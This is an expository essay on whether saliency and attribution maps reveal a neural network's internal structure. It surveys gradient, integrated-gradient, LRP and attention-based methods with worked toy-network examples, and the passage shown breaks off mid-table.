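# Whether saliency attribution maps reveal the internal structure of neural networks

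## What a saliency map is and what "internal structure" means

A saliency map, or attribution map, gives every part of a neural network's input a score for how much that part matters to one of the network's outputs. In a photograph the parts are pixels, and the map is usually a second picture of the same size, bright where the scores run high. In a sentence the parts are words, and darker shading marks the words with higher scores. Researchers have drawn such maps since about 2010 to explain single predictions: why this photograph came out as "greyhound", why that film review came out as negative. The names have multiplied. Christoph Molnar, in the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, lists seven, among them "sensitivity map" and "feature relevance". (Vision scientists use "saliency map" for something else, a picture of where people's eyes land first.)

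A saliency map summarizes a long computation in a form that a person can take in at a glance. Researchers disagree about what this summary preserves. Many have read saliency maps as showing what happens inside the network, while others hold that a map shows only how the output responds to the input and doesn't explain the computation in between. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what "internal structure" means.

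### How a layered network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An image goes in as the brightness of its pixels, and a sentence as a list of numbers for each word. The network has layers of hidden units between its input and output. Each hidden unit is a single number computed from the previous layer. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum, u. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, u), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

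Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1. Inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 give 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5, and ReLU leaves the 0.5 unchanged. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum drops to −0.7 and the unit outputs zero. Small changes to either input then leave the output at zero. Without a nonlinearity such as ReLU, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The nonlinearity makes the effect of one input depend on which units the rest of the input has switched on.

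The final layer produces one raw score for each possible answer, the logit. A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Here S_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Logits of 2 for "dog" and 0 for "cat" give the dog a probability of about 88 per cent. That probability can rise because the dog's logit rises or only because the cat's falls, so a map of the logit can differ from a map of the probability.

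Engineers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), in almost all cases the developers do not understand the mechanisms that result. Yet anyone who has the file of weights can compute every internal number exactly and change any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the situation to that of a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of a body. Knowing those reactions would still leave most of biology unexplained.

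### Where the practice came from

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) described a modern classifier as a "black box". Existing methods could rank the inputs that mattered on average over a whole data set, but they wrote that only decision trees gave reasons for a single case. They proposed taking the input gradient at that case, which is the rate at which an output changes as each part of the input changes slightly. For a handwritten "two", the resulting picture marked where ink would have to appear to push the classifier towards "eight". They also applied the method to 6,512 chemical compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, to find which substructures raised the predicted chance that a compound causes mutations.

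None of those classifiers was a deep network, and some gave only labels, not probabilities. For these, Baehrens and colleagues fitted a stand-in model to the labels and took its gradient. This means, as they note without objection, that two classifiers that agree on all labels receive exactly the same explanation, even if they work differently inside.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the idea to deep image classifiers. Their convolutional network, whose early layers slide small filters across the picture, had learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs. For a given photograph and class, they computed the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every pixel, kept the largest magnitude among the pixel's colour channels, and plotted the result. This required only one backward pass through the network. They expected the bright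 pixels to coincide with the object, and used the maps to locate objects.

At about the same time, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used a cruder method to produce the same kind of picture, covering part of the image and measuring how far the class score fell. *Salience Maps*, a course chapter by Bau (2024), describes how Zeiler and Fergus slid a small grey square across each photograph. Covering the dog's face greatly lowered the score for "Pomeranian", while covering most other places had little effect.

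In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied gradient maps to sentences. For "I hate the movie", the word "hate" stood out in the maps from all three networks they compared.

Translation research had by then produced its own kind of map, a grid of attention weights. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes a network that translates English into French. For each French word it produces, the network forms a weighted average of vectors, one for each position in the English sentence. An attention weight is the share that one position's vector takes in that average, and the shares add up to one. The paper plots these weights with English words along one side of the grid and French words along the other. In the row for "zone", the bright cell is under "Area", two words further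 on than a word-for-word reading would put it, because French reverses the order of "European Economic Area". For the "l'" of "l'homme", the weight spreads over both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

Bahdanau and colleagues read the weights as the importance of each source position. As a possible picture of what happens inside the network, attention weights have one advantage over gradients, which is that the network computes them on its way to the output, whereas a gradient is a rate that an observer works out afterwards. But the vector at each position is designed to carry information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words, so a large weight at "Area" applies to information about other words as well as "Area" itself.

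### Four meanings of "internal structure"

In its weakest sense, "internal structure" means the network's input-output function, or which output it gives for each possible input. People who look at a saliency map and talk about "what the model has learned" often mean this function, although strictly speaking it is not internal.

The weights are a stronger candidate for internal structure. Different sets of weights can compute the same function, so learning about the weights means learning more than which function the network computes. But the raw numbers explain little on their own.

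The features that hidden units represent are more informative. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a 2022 note, Chris Olah says that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. One easy definition is a nameable property of the input, such as the presence of a curve or a car, that the network encodes as a direction in the space of its hidden-unit values. Olah prefers a vaguer definition, in which features are whatever independent units a representation breaks down into, whether or not people have a name for them. A feature need not correspond to a single hidden unit, and many hidden units respond to several unrelated things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, adapting work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, set three tests for saying that a pattern of internal activity represents some property. The pattern must carry information about the property.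 The network must use that information, so that performance drops when an experimenter removes it. Finally, the experimenter must be able to cause an error by introducing the pattern when the property is absent.

In its strongest sense, "internal structure" means the causal steps of the computation, that is, which internal quantities produce which others and how changing one would affect the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, give the example of a language model that continues "ABABA" with "B". Part of the explanation is a pair of components that work together, one that picks out an earlier "A" and another that picks out the letter after it. A saliency map of this prediction could correctly mark the earlier letters without showing that separate components carry out these two steps.

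A saliency map can be correct without showing how a result is computed. Suppose two taxi firms both charge £2 a mile and £2 a bag, regardless of the number of passengers. One firm's meter adds the miles to the bags and doubles the total, while the other's doubles each number first and then adds the results. A five-mile ride with one bag costs £12 with either firm. A saliency map of the fare correctly assigns 2 to miles, 2 to bags and 0 to passengers for both meters on every journey.

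The map cannot distinguish the two cabs, but their meters differ inside. The red meter has a 6 where the blue one has a 10 and a 2. Their weights differ because they apply different multipliers at different stages. Their features also differ, because the red meter contains a quantity, miles plus bags, that occurs nowhere in the blue one. Setting that quantity to zero reduces the red fare to zero, while setting the blue meter's mileage figure to zero still leaves a fare of £2.

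The example shows that a map can be right about the function while giving no information about the rest. It does not show that maps of real networks are always this limited, since a particular architecture and training procedure may leave far fewer ways to compute a given function than a meter-builder has. The meters are also an easier case for a map than a deep network, because their gradient is the same on every journey, while a network's can change from one photograph to the next.

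### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it matches what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers constantly conflate the two, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. The worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but is unfaithful.

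Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because the highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust wrong answers, even though the maps would bear no relation to the model's computation. So neither people's approval of a map nor their performance with it shows that the map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people who could tell by inspection whether an explanation fitted the model would already understand the model and need no explanation.

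Li and colleagues report a case that illustrates this difficulty. A simple recurrent network, which takes in a sentence word by word, rated "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, but its gradient map emphasised only the clause about the plot. The map looks wrong, and Li and colleagues took it as a limitation of the method, perhaps because first derivatives are too rough a guide to a highly nonlinear network. But the map may have accurately shown where a small change would have moved the score most. If so, the mistake is to assume that the network relied most on the words its score was most sensitive to.

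What counts as faithful depends on which sense of internal structure is meant. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the published testing assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models that make the same predictions differently. In the taxi example, a method that could tell the red meter from the blue one would fail the test because it could tell them apart. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption without defending it, and it seems defensible only if "reasoning process" means no more than the function the model computes.

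Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate stages also match the model's, layer by layer. A saliency map has no intermediate stages to compare, so on its own it can hardly meet the stricter standard.

Perfect faithfulness is probably too much to ask of any explanation, because every explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg call it a "unicorn" and argue for judging degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Researchers still don't agree on how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary by task and model.

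### Two starting positions

In the early papers, researchers hoped saliency maps would reveal how neural networks work internally. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to understand the aspects of visual appearance "captured inside a deep model". Li and colleagues wrote that their visualizations "shed important light on how neural models work", though they called them only an initial step. A later survey, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), states as a matter of course that users easily understand why a model makes a decision by examining the most salient parts of the input.

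The hope that saliency maps reveal internal structure has a reasonable basis. In a model that is just one weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so the map shows the entire mechanism. In a deep network, the gradient still passes backwards through the weights and active hidden units, so it probably carries some information about them. An explanation in terms of inputs can also be more useful than a full account of the algorithm. Someone who has been denied a loan, for example, usually wants to know which entries on the form counted against them.

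The opposing view is that a map describes only behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) states that "a saliency map may reveal sensitivity without explaining mechanism". Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits (sets of internal parts and connections that carry out one behaviour) from saliency methods, which then dominated work on image classifiers but faced growing scepticism.

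Olah compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's binary code, the hidden-unit values to its memory, and the features to its variables. Both the program and the network have far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand them by trying each one. On Olah's account, researchers who use saliency maps get around this by studying the network's behaviour near one data point. A reverse engineer instead reads the code, which is long but finite and determines the program's behaviour on every input.

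Sharkey and colleagues describe the difference as one between asking why a model made a particular decision and asking how it solves a general class of problems. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, likewise assign "why" to explainability and "how" to interpretability. In practice, the two overlap. Mechanistic researchers also plot attention patterns as saliency maps, as Saphra and Wiegreffe point out, though they more often check the result by intervention, setting an internal value by hand and measuring how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues also count attribution among the tools for finding what activates an internal component.

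## How gradient and attention methods score the inputs

A saliency map assigns a score to every part of the input, but the prediction it explains is a single number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many sets of scores fit the same prediction. Each method therefore relies on its own definition of what it means for an input to matter.

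How much depends on that definition is easiest to see in a network small enough to work by hand. Network A has two inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At x = (2, 1) the first hidden unit is 2 + 1 = 3 and the second is 2 − 1 = 1, so the output is 3 − 1 = 2. The share of this output attributed to x1 ranges from zero to two thirds, depending on the method.

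### Gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients

The simplest map is the input gradient, ∂f/∂x. Simonyan and colleagues justified it as a local approximation because, near a given photograph, the network behaves much like a weighted sum w·x + b, where w is the gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes the gradient from the output backwards. It multiplies by the weight at each connection and adds the results at each unit. At a ReLU, it passes the signal on if the unit was on and blocks it otherwise.

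In network A, both hidden units are active at (2, 1). The output's derivative is 1 with respect to the first hidden unit and −1 with respect to the second. Input x1 enters both hidden units with weight 1, so its gradient is 1 − 1 = 0. Input x2 enters the first with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, so its gradient is 1 + 1 = 2. The gradient map is therefore (0, 2).

The zero score for x1 is correct. While both hidden units are on, f(x) simplifies to 2·x2, so a small change to x1 does not affect the output. But x1 feeds both hidden units, and the change alters both of them in ways that cancel at the output. An input with no connection to the network would also score zero, so a reader cannot distinguish the two cases from the map alone. The zero also holds only for small changes. If x1 drops to 0, the second unit switches off and the output falls from 2 to 1.

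A gradient measures sensitivity, and people often want to know about contribution instead. *Gradient × input* multiplies each input's gradient by the input's value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂f/∂x

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) write in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners debug linear models by inspecting the products of coefficients and feature values, and that gradient × input is the natural counterpart for a deep network. For network A it gives (2 × 0, 1 × 2) = (0, 2), which matches the gradient only because x2 equals 1. An input of zero, such as a black pixel encoded as 0, always scores zero, whatever its gradient.

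Both methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give x a score of zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, compares the input x with a baseline x̄ and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

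IG_i(x) = (x_i − x̄_i) × ∫ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In practice, a program computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the exact value. They used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. In the flat example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, so the attribution for x is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

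Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means the scores always add up to f(x) − f(x̄), where x̄ is the baseline. For network A with a baseline of (0, 0), the points on the line from the baseline to the input are (2α, α). Both hidden units stay on along this line, so the gradient is always (0, 2). The scores are therefore (0, 2), which add up to the output of 2.

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs, which can depend heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 1), which sets only x1 to zero, network A's output starts at 1. The second hidden unit is off for the first half of the line, and there x1 has a gradient of 1. The scores become (1, 0). They still add up to the change in output, from 1 to 2, but x1, which had no credit before, now gets all of it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives a near-zero output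 and carries no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's vector. They concede that an image of pure noise would also signify the absence of objects.

For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every point, so integrated gradients equal (x − x̄) ⊙ w, where x̄ is the baseline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mistakenly has w/2 in place of w because of a stray α inside the integral. With w = 3, x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the output rises by 6, but the halved formula accounts for only 3 of it. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument at that point, which is about how the saliency map looks.

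Sundararajan and colleagues drew such maps for a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The map showed this pattern but not its cause, which they found by examining the architecture. The network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute equally. They also write that their work has not addressed interactions between inputs or "the logic employed by the network".

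### SmoothGrad

In deep image classifiers the gradient often varies sharply from one pixel to the next, and the map looks like static. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, draws a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

E_sg(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + g_i), where each g_i is noise with standard deviation σ

E can be the gradient or any other map. Averaging the gradient changes nothing in a linear model, where the gradient is the same everywhere, but it does change the scores in network A. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each input, x2 exceeds x1 in about 8 per cent of the copies. In those copies the second hidden unit is off and the gradient is (1, 1). The average is roughly (0.08, 1.92), so x1 now has a small positive score, which more noise would increase. SmoothGrad describes a neighbourhood of the input, and the user sets its size by choosing σ.

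### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

*Guided backpropagation* alters the gradient calculation itself. At every ReLU, the signal travelling backwards gets through only if the unit was on and the signal is positive:

R_below = R_above if the unit was on and R_above > 0, and 0 otherwise

The rule is meant to show more clearly which inputs support the output. In network A, the signal that reaches the second hidden unit is −1, which the rule replaces with 0. Only the first hidden unit passes a signal down, so the map is (1, 1). This is the gradient of the first hidden unit, not of the output. Near (2, 1), the output does not respond to x1 because the two paths cancel, but the map misses this because the rule deleted one of them. Wang and colleagues call it a clear drawback that the method cannot identify inputs that lower the output.

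*Grad-CAM* (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) starts from hidden units instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier consists of channels, each a small grid showing how strongly one learned filter responds at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class logit with respect to every cell of channel k and averages it over the grid. This gives the channel a weight a_k. The map is the weighted sum of the channels A_k, without the negative values:

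map = ReLU(Σ_k a_k A_k)

Grad-CAM then enlarges its small grid to the size of the photograph. The enlarged map is meant to locate the evidence for one particular class, but its resolution is low. To get finer detail, people multiply it by a guided backpropagation map, a combination called Guided Grad-CAM.

Network A has no grid of this kind, but its two hidden units can serve as two channels of a one-cell picture. The channels have weights 1 and −1 and values 3 and 1, so Grad-CAM returns ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, a single score for both inputs. Grad-CAM computes the contributions of the channels separately before summing them, but it cannot separate inputs that share a cell.

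### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed dividing the output's value among the pixels in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its own value. It divides this among the units that feed it, they divide their shares among the units below, and so on down to the pixels. The total must stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement called conservation. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

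Bach and colleagues define layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) by constraints like this one, and many ways of dividing the relevance satisfy them. Their basic rule divides it in proportion to what each lower unit contributed. If unit i has the value a_i and connects to unit k with weight w_ik, then the relevance it receives from k is

R_i←k = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

In network A the output has relevance 2, and the hidden units contributed 3 and −1. The first therefore receives 2 × 3/2 = 3 and the second 2 × (−1)/2 = −1. The first hidden unit passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2, and the second passes −2 to x1 and +1 to x2. These sum to the map (0, 2), the same as gradient × input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) note in *When Explanations Lie* that the two methods give the same result in any network made up only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling (a step that keeps the largest value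 in a region). But LRP also scores each hidden unit, and those scores show the opposing paths through which x1 acts. The final map doesn't show these paths because the 2 and −2 passed to x1 cancel.

Negative relevance can also be informative in the finished map. Bach and colleagues explained the score that a network trained on handwritten digits gave to "6" when shown a picture of a "2". The lower part of the 2 received high positive relevance, since a 6 has ink there too. The arc at the top, which a 6 lacks, received enough negative relevance to make the total negative.

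The proportional rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 10 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1, and the two shares are 100 times and −99 times the relevance to be divided. Bach and colleagues give two remedies. One adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance. The other handles positive and negative contributions separately:

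R_i←k = R_k × (α z⁺_ik / z⁺_k + β z⁻_ik / z⁻_k), with α + β = 1

Here z_ik is the contribution a_i w_ik, the signs + and − mark its positive and negative parts, and z_k is the corresponding total. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the *positive-only rule*. (Sixt and colleagues write the second term with a minus sign, so their condition is α − β = 1, but the positive-only case is the same.) In network A, the output's only positive contribution comes from the first hidden unit, so that unit receives the full 2. The inputs x1 and x2 contributed 2 and 1 to that unit, so they receive 4/3 and 2/3.

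Positive-only LRP conserves the total but ranks x1 above x2, the reverse of the gradient's ranking. Like guided backpropagation, it removes the cancellation by ignoring the second hidden unit. Sixt and colleagues found that its maps hardly depend on the network's later layers.

| Method, for network A at (2, 1) | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
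| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | about 0.08 | about 1.92 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| LRP, proportional rule | 0 | 2 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 4/3 | 2/3 |

### How attention works

Attention maps come from a network's attention steps. The translation network of Bahdanau and colleagues had one such step. The transformer, the type of network behind most current language models and many image classifiers, has many in succession. It splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) or a picture into square patches, and gives each position a vector. Each layer then updates every vector with information from the other positions.

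The part that does this is the attention head. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, set out its arithmetic. The head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which produces a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares that position's query q_i with the key k_j of every position j, and softmax turns the results into attention weights that add up to one:

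α_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d)

The number d is the length of the key vectors. The head's output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by α_ij, after multiplication by one more learned matrix. Because that last step is linear, one can apply it to each value beforehand and write

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is the transformed value from position j. Suppose there are two positions, with match scores of 1.1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If the transformed values are the single numbers 0.2 and 4, the output is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.15.

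A layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own matrices. BERT-base, a widely studied language model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one sentence produces 144 grids of attention weights. The layer adds the heads' output to the existing vector at each position (a residual connection). A feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Many classifiers add a special classification token to the input and base the prediction on its final vector.

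### Raw weights, rollout and value norms

The most direct attention map uses the raw weights. A user picks a layer, averages its heads and plots the row for the classification token. But the vectors in higher layers no longer correspond to single words. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In the examples they plotted, the raw weights were almost uniform above the third layer. They suggest that by then the vectors may all carry similar information, so it matters little which one receives the weight.

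Their *attention rollout* traces the weights back to the input. Because of the residual connection, each position keeps its old vector and adds the attended ones, so Abnar and Zuidema average the attention grid W with the identity matrix I, which stands for each position attending to itself:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

They then multiply these matrices from layer to layer. Each product sums over all the paths from a position in the top layer to an input token, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. A case with two tokens and two layers shows the effect:

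| | Raw weights on positions 1 and 2 | After averaging with I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Layer 2, position 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Layer 2, position 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |

Suppose the prediction depends on position 1 of the second layer, whose raw attention weights are 0.2 for position 1 and 0.8 for position 2. Rollout gives the first input token a score of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 and the second 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34. This reverses the order given by the raw weights, partly because of the residual connection and partly because position 2 had taken in much of token 1 in the first layer.

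Abnar and Zuidema also propose *attention flow*, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest amount that could flow from the top position to each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, flow gives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for token 1 and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 for token 2. The values need not add up to one because the method calculates each token's flow separately.

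To test these maps, Abnar and Zuidema replaced the words of each sentence one at a time with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the raw weights of the final layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, but the raw weights of the first layer already reached 0.69. For a pretrained model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of reviews, they compared the maps with input gradients instead, and no method had a correlation above 0.14.

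Rollout rests on strong assumptions. It treats every layer's output as half the old vector and half the result of attention, although a trained layer may add much or little. It also leaves out the values and the feed-forward blocks. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution, and add that when each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most text generators, rollout is biased towards the start of the text unless the user corrects for it.

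Kobayashi and colleagues include the values that attention weights leave out. They score each position by the length of the vector it contributes to a head's output, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. In the two-position head above, the first position has three times the weight of the second but scores only 0.15, while the second scores 1.0.

The same thing happens in BERT on a large scale. Earlier studies had found very large attention weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and found that the separator's transformed vectors were short, and shorter where the weights were larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). Heads that appear from their weights to concentrate on the separator therefore take very little from it. Very frequent words such as "the" also tend to have short vectors, which the raw weights don't reveal because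 they have almost no relation to frequency.

A score based on a vector's length ignores its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel in the sum, like the two paths from x1 in network A, but each would still receive a high score. The method also describes only one attention step at a time, so it does not show what later layers do with the result.

### Adding gradients and relevance

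Rollout draws the same map whichever class one asks about. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is identical to the map for "cat", because nothing in the calculation refers to the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, make it depend on the class. For each attention weight they compute two further numbers: the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, and a relevance score that a modified form of LRP passes down from the class. They multiply the two, set negative products to zero, average over the heads and add the identity matrix:

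Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

Multiplying these matrices across the layers, as in rollout, gives the final map. A head whose attention contributes nothing to the "dog" score then drops out of the map for "dog", however large its attention weights. A later version by the same group leaves out the relevance and uses only the attention weights and their gradients, according to *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that this version can show only positive contributions, not evidence against the class.

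Achtibat and colleagues instead extend LRP to every operation in a transformer, and their map does not start from the attention weights. The difficult step is multiplying the attention weights by the values, since both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* gives each factor half the relevance of their product. In the two-position head, suppose the output of 1.15 has relevance 1.15. The values then receive 0.075 and 0.5, half of the contributions of 0.15 and 1.0, and the attention weights receive the same amounts.

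The half that goes to the weights has to pass back through softmax to the match scores. If score z_i produced weight α_i, and that weight has relevance R_i, the rule is

R(z_i) = z_i × (R_i − α_i Σ_j R_j)

For the first position, this gives 1.1 × (0.075 − 0.75 × 0.575), or about −0.39. The result is negative because a higher match score for the first position would take weight away from the second, which supplies most of the output. The second position receives no relevance because its match score is 0. The rule does not pass on all the relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues assign the rest to a hidden bias because softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero.

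CP-LRP, an earlier extension of LRP, avoids this step. *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which introduced it, attributes the unreliability of gradient explanations mainly to attention heads and to layer normalization, which rescales each vector. CP-LRP treats the attention weights and the normalization's rescaling factor as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In the example, the values would receive 0.15 and 1.0. CP-LRP therefore explains what the head moved, given where it attended, while AttnLRP also traces why it attended there.

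Whether AttnLRP or CP-LRP is more faithful depends on the test. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of their scores and measured how fast the model's confidence fell. AttnLRP scored higher than every other method they tried. For next-word prediction in the language model LLaMa 2, it scored 10.93 and CP-LRP scored 7.85. Plain rollout scored −3.49, worse than a random order at −0.07, perhaps partly because of its bias towards early tokens. But in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed one token at a time from the inputs to BERT sentiment classifiers and found that CP-LRP matched the effects of removal better than AttnLRP did. They also show that splitting relevance in half makes the scores depend on the order in which a network multiplies its factors.

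### Transformer methods in 2025 and 2026

Attention rollout is still in use, sometimes in its original form. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it, with the same half-and-half formula, to a transformer that inspects industrial products. The paper justifies using rollout instead of Grad-CAM on the grounds that the attention grids are part of the route by which information reaches the classification token. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" more cautiously, to mean only what the rollout matrices encode, not the exact evolution of the hidden vectors.

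Rollout's plain average gives useless heads the same weight as decisive ones, so other work changes how the heads are combined. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) weights the attention maps by gradients computed through all the later processing, including the nonlinear steps that rollout leaves out.

AttnLRP is also used for more than drawing maps. To reduce false statements by models that handle both text and images, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses its rules while the model is running. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a faster form of AttnLRP to forecasting models. This form multiplies the input by a gradient with altered rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalization steps, and requires only one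 backward pass per prediction.

LRP needs a suitable rule for every operation, and researchers keep finding gaps. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early LRP implementations for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* reports that existing versions break conservation because they overlook positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid these gaps by working through the graph of elementary operations that the software records for any network.

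*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer to produce maps for image transformers instead of using fixed rules. During training, a program removes pixels from a photograph in the order of the explainer's scores, and separately adds them to a blank image in the same order. The explainer learns to make the class probability fall quickly as pixels are removed and rise quickly as they are added. Once trained, it needs only one forward pass for a new photograph, and its maps follow the outlines of objects more closely than maps made of patches.

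## Mathematical results on what gradients reveal about a network

An input gradient depends only on the function a network computes. If two networks give the same output for every input, their outputs also change at the same rate when the input changes, so their gradient maps are identical even if their weights differ. Sundararajan and colleagues say that every attribution method should give identical maps for such networks, a property they call *implementation invariance*. A method with this property cannot tell the networks apart.

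### Two networks with one function

Network A, ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), has a twin. Any number u equals ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). One can therefore replace each hidden unit of A with a mirror image that is on wherever the original is off, and add a weighted sum of the inputs to make up the difference. In that sum the x1 terms cancel and the x2 terms add up, which gives network B:

f(x) = 2·x2 + ReLU(−x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

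At the input (2, 1), both networks output 2 and have the gradient (0, 2). Both hidden units are active in A, while in B both are inactive and the whole output comes through the direct connection from x2. Setting the hidden units to zero would therefore reduce A's output to 0 but leave B's at 2. The gradient with respect to x1 is zero in A because the contributions of two active paths cancel, and in B because both paths are inactive.

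| At (2, 1) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 3 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Output | 2 | 2 |
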